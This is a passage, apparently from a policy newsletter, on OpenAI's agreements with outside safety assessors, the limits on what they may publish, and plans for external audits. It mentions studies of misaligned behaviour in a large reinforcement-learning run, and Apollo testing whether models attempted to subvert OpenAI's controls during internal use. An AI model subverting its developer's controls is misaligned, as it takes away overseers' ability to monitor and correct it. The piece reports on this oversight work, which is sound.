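| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; a wider assessment of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
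| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are better than those METR had in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something, so readers will know that information is missing, but an employee who knows of an unrecorded near miss still cannot get it into the report without OpenAI's help.

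One of the claims Apollo will test is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. This kind of claim about operating experience belongs in a safety case, and a single well-documented attempt would disprove it. METR had also proposed to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower study.

Thezvi thinks the agreements are worthwhile but fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make similar complaints. They know the company well but are in dispute with it. OpenAI has security reasons for restricting access, and the agreements are only a first phase. A second assessment by Transluce, planned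 for early 2027, should include information on how test results influence model release decisions.

OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify the results.

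California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual outside audits, and lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed. Illinois has since passed the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor required by law is harder to dismiss than one invited by the company, but if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, it keeps some influence over how thorough the audit is.
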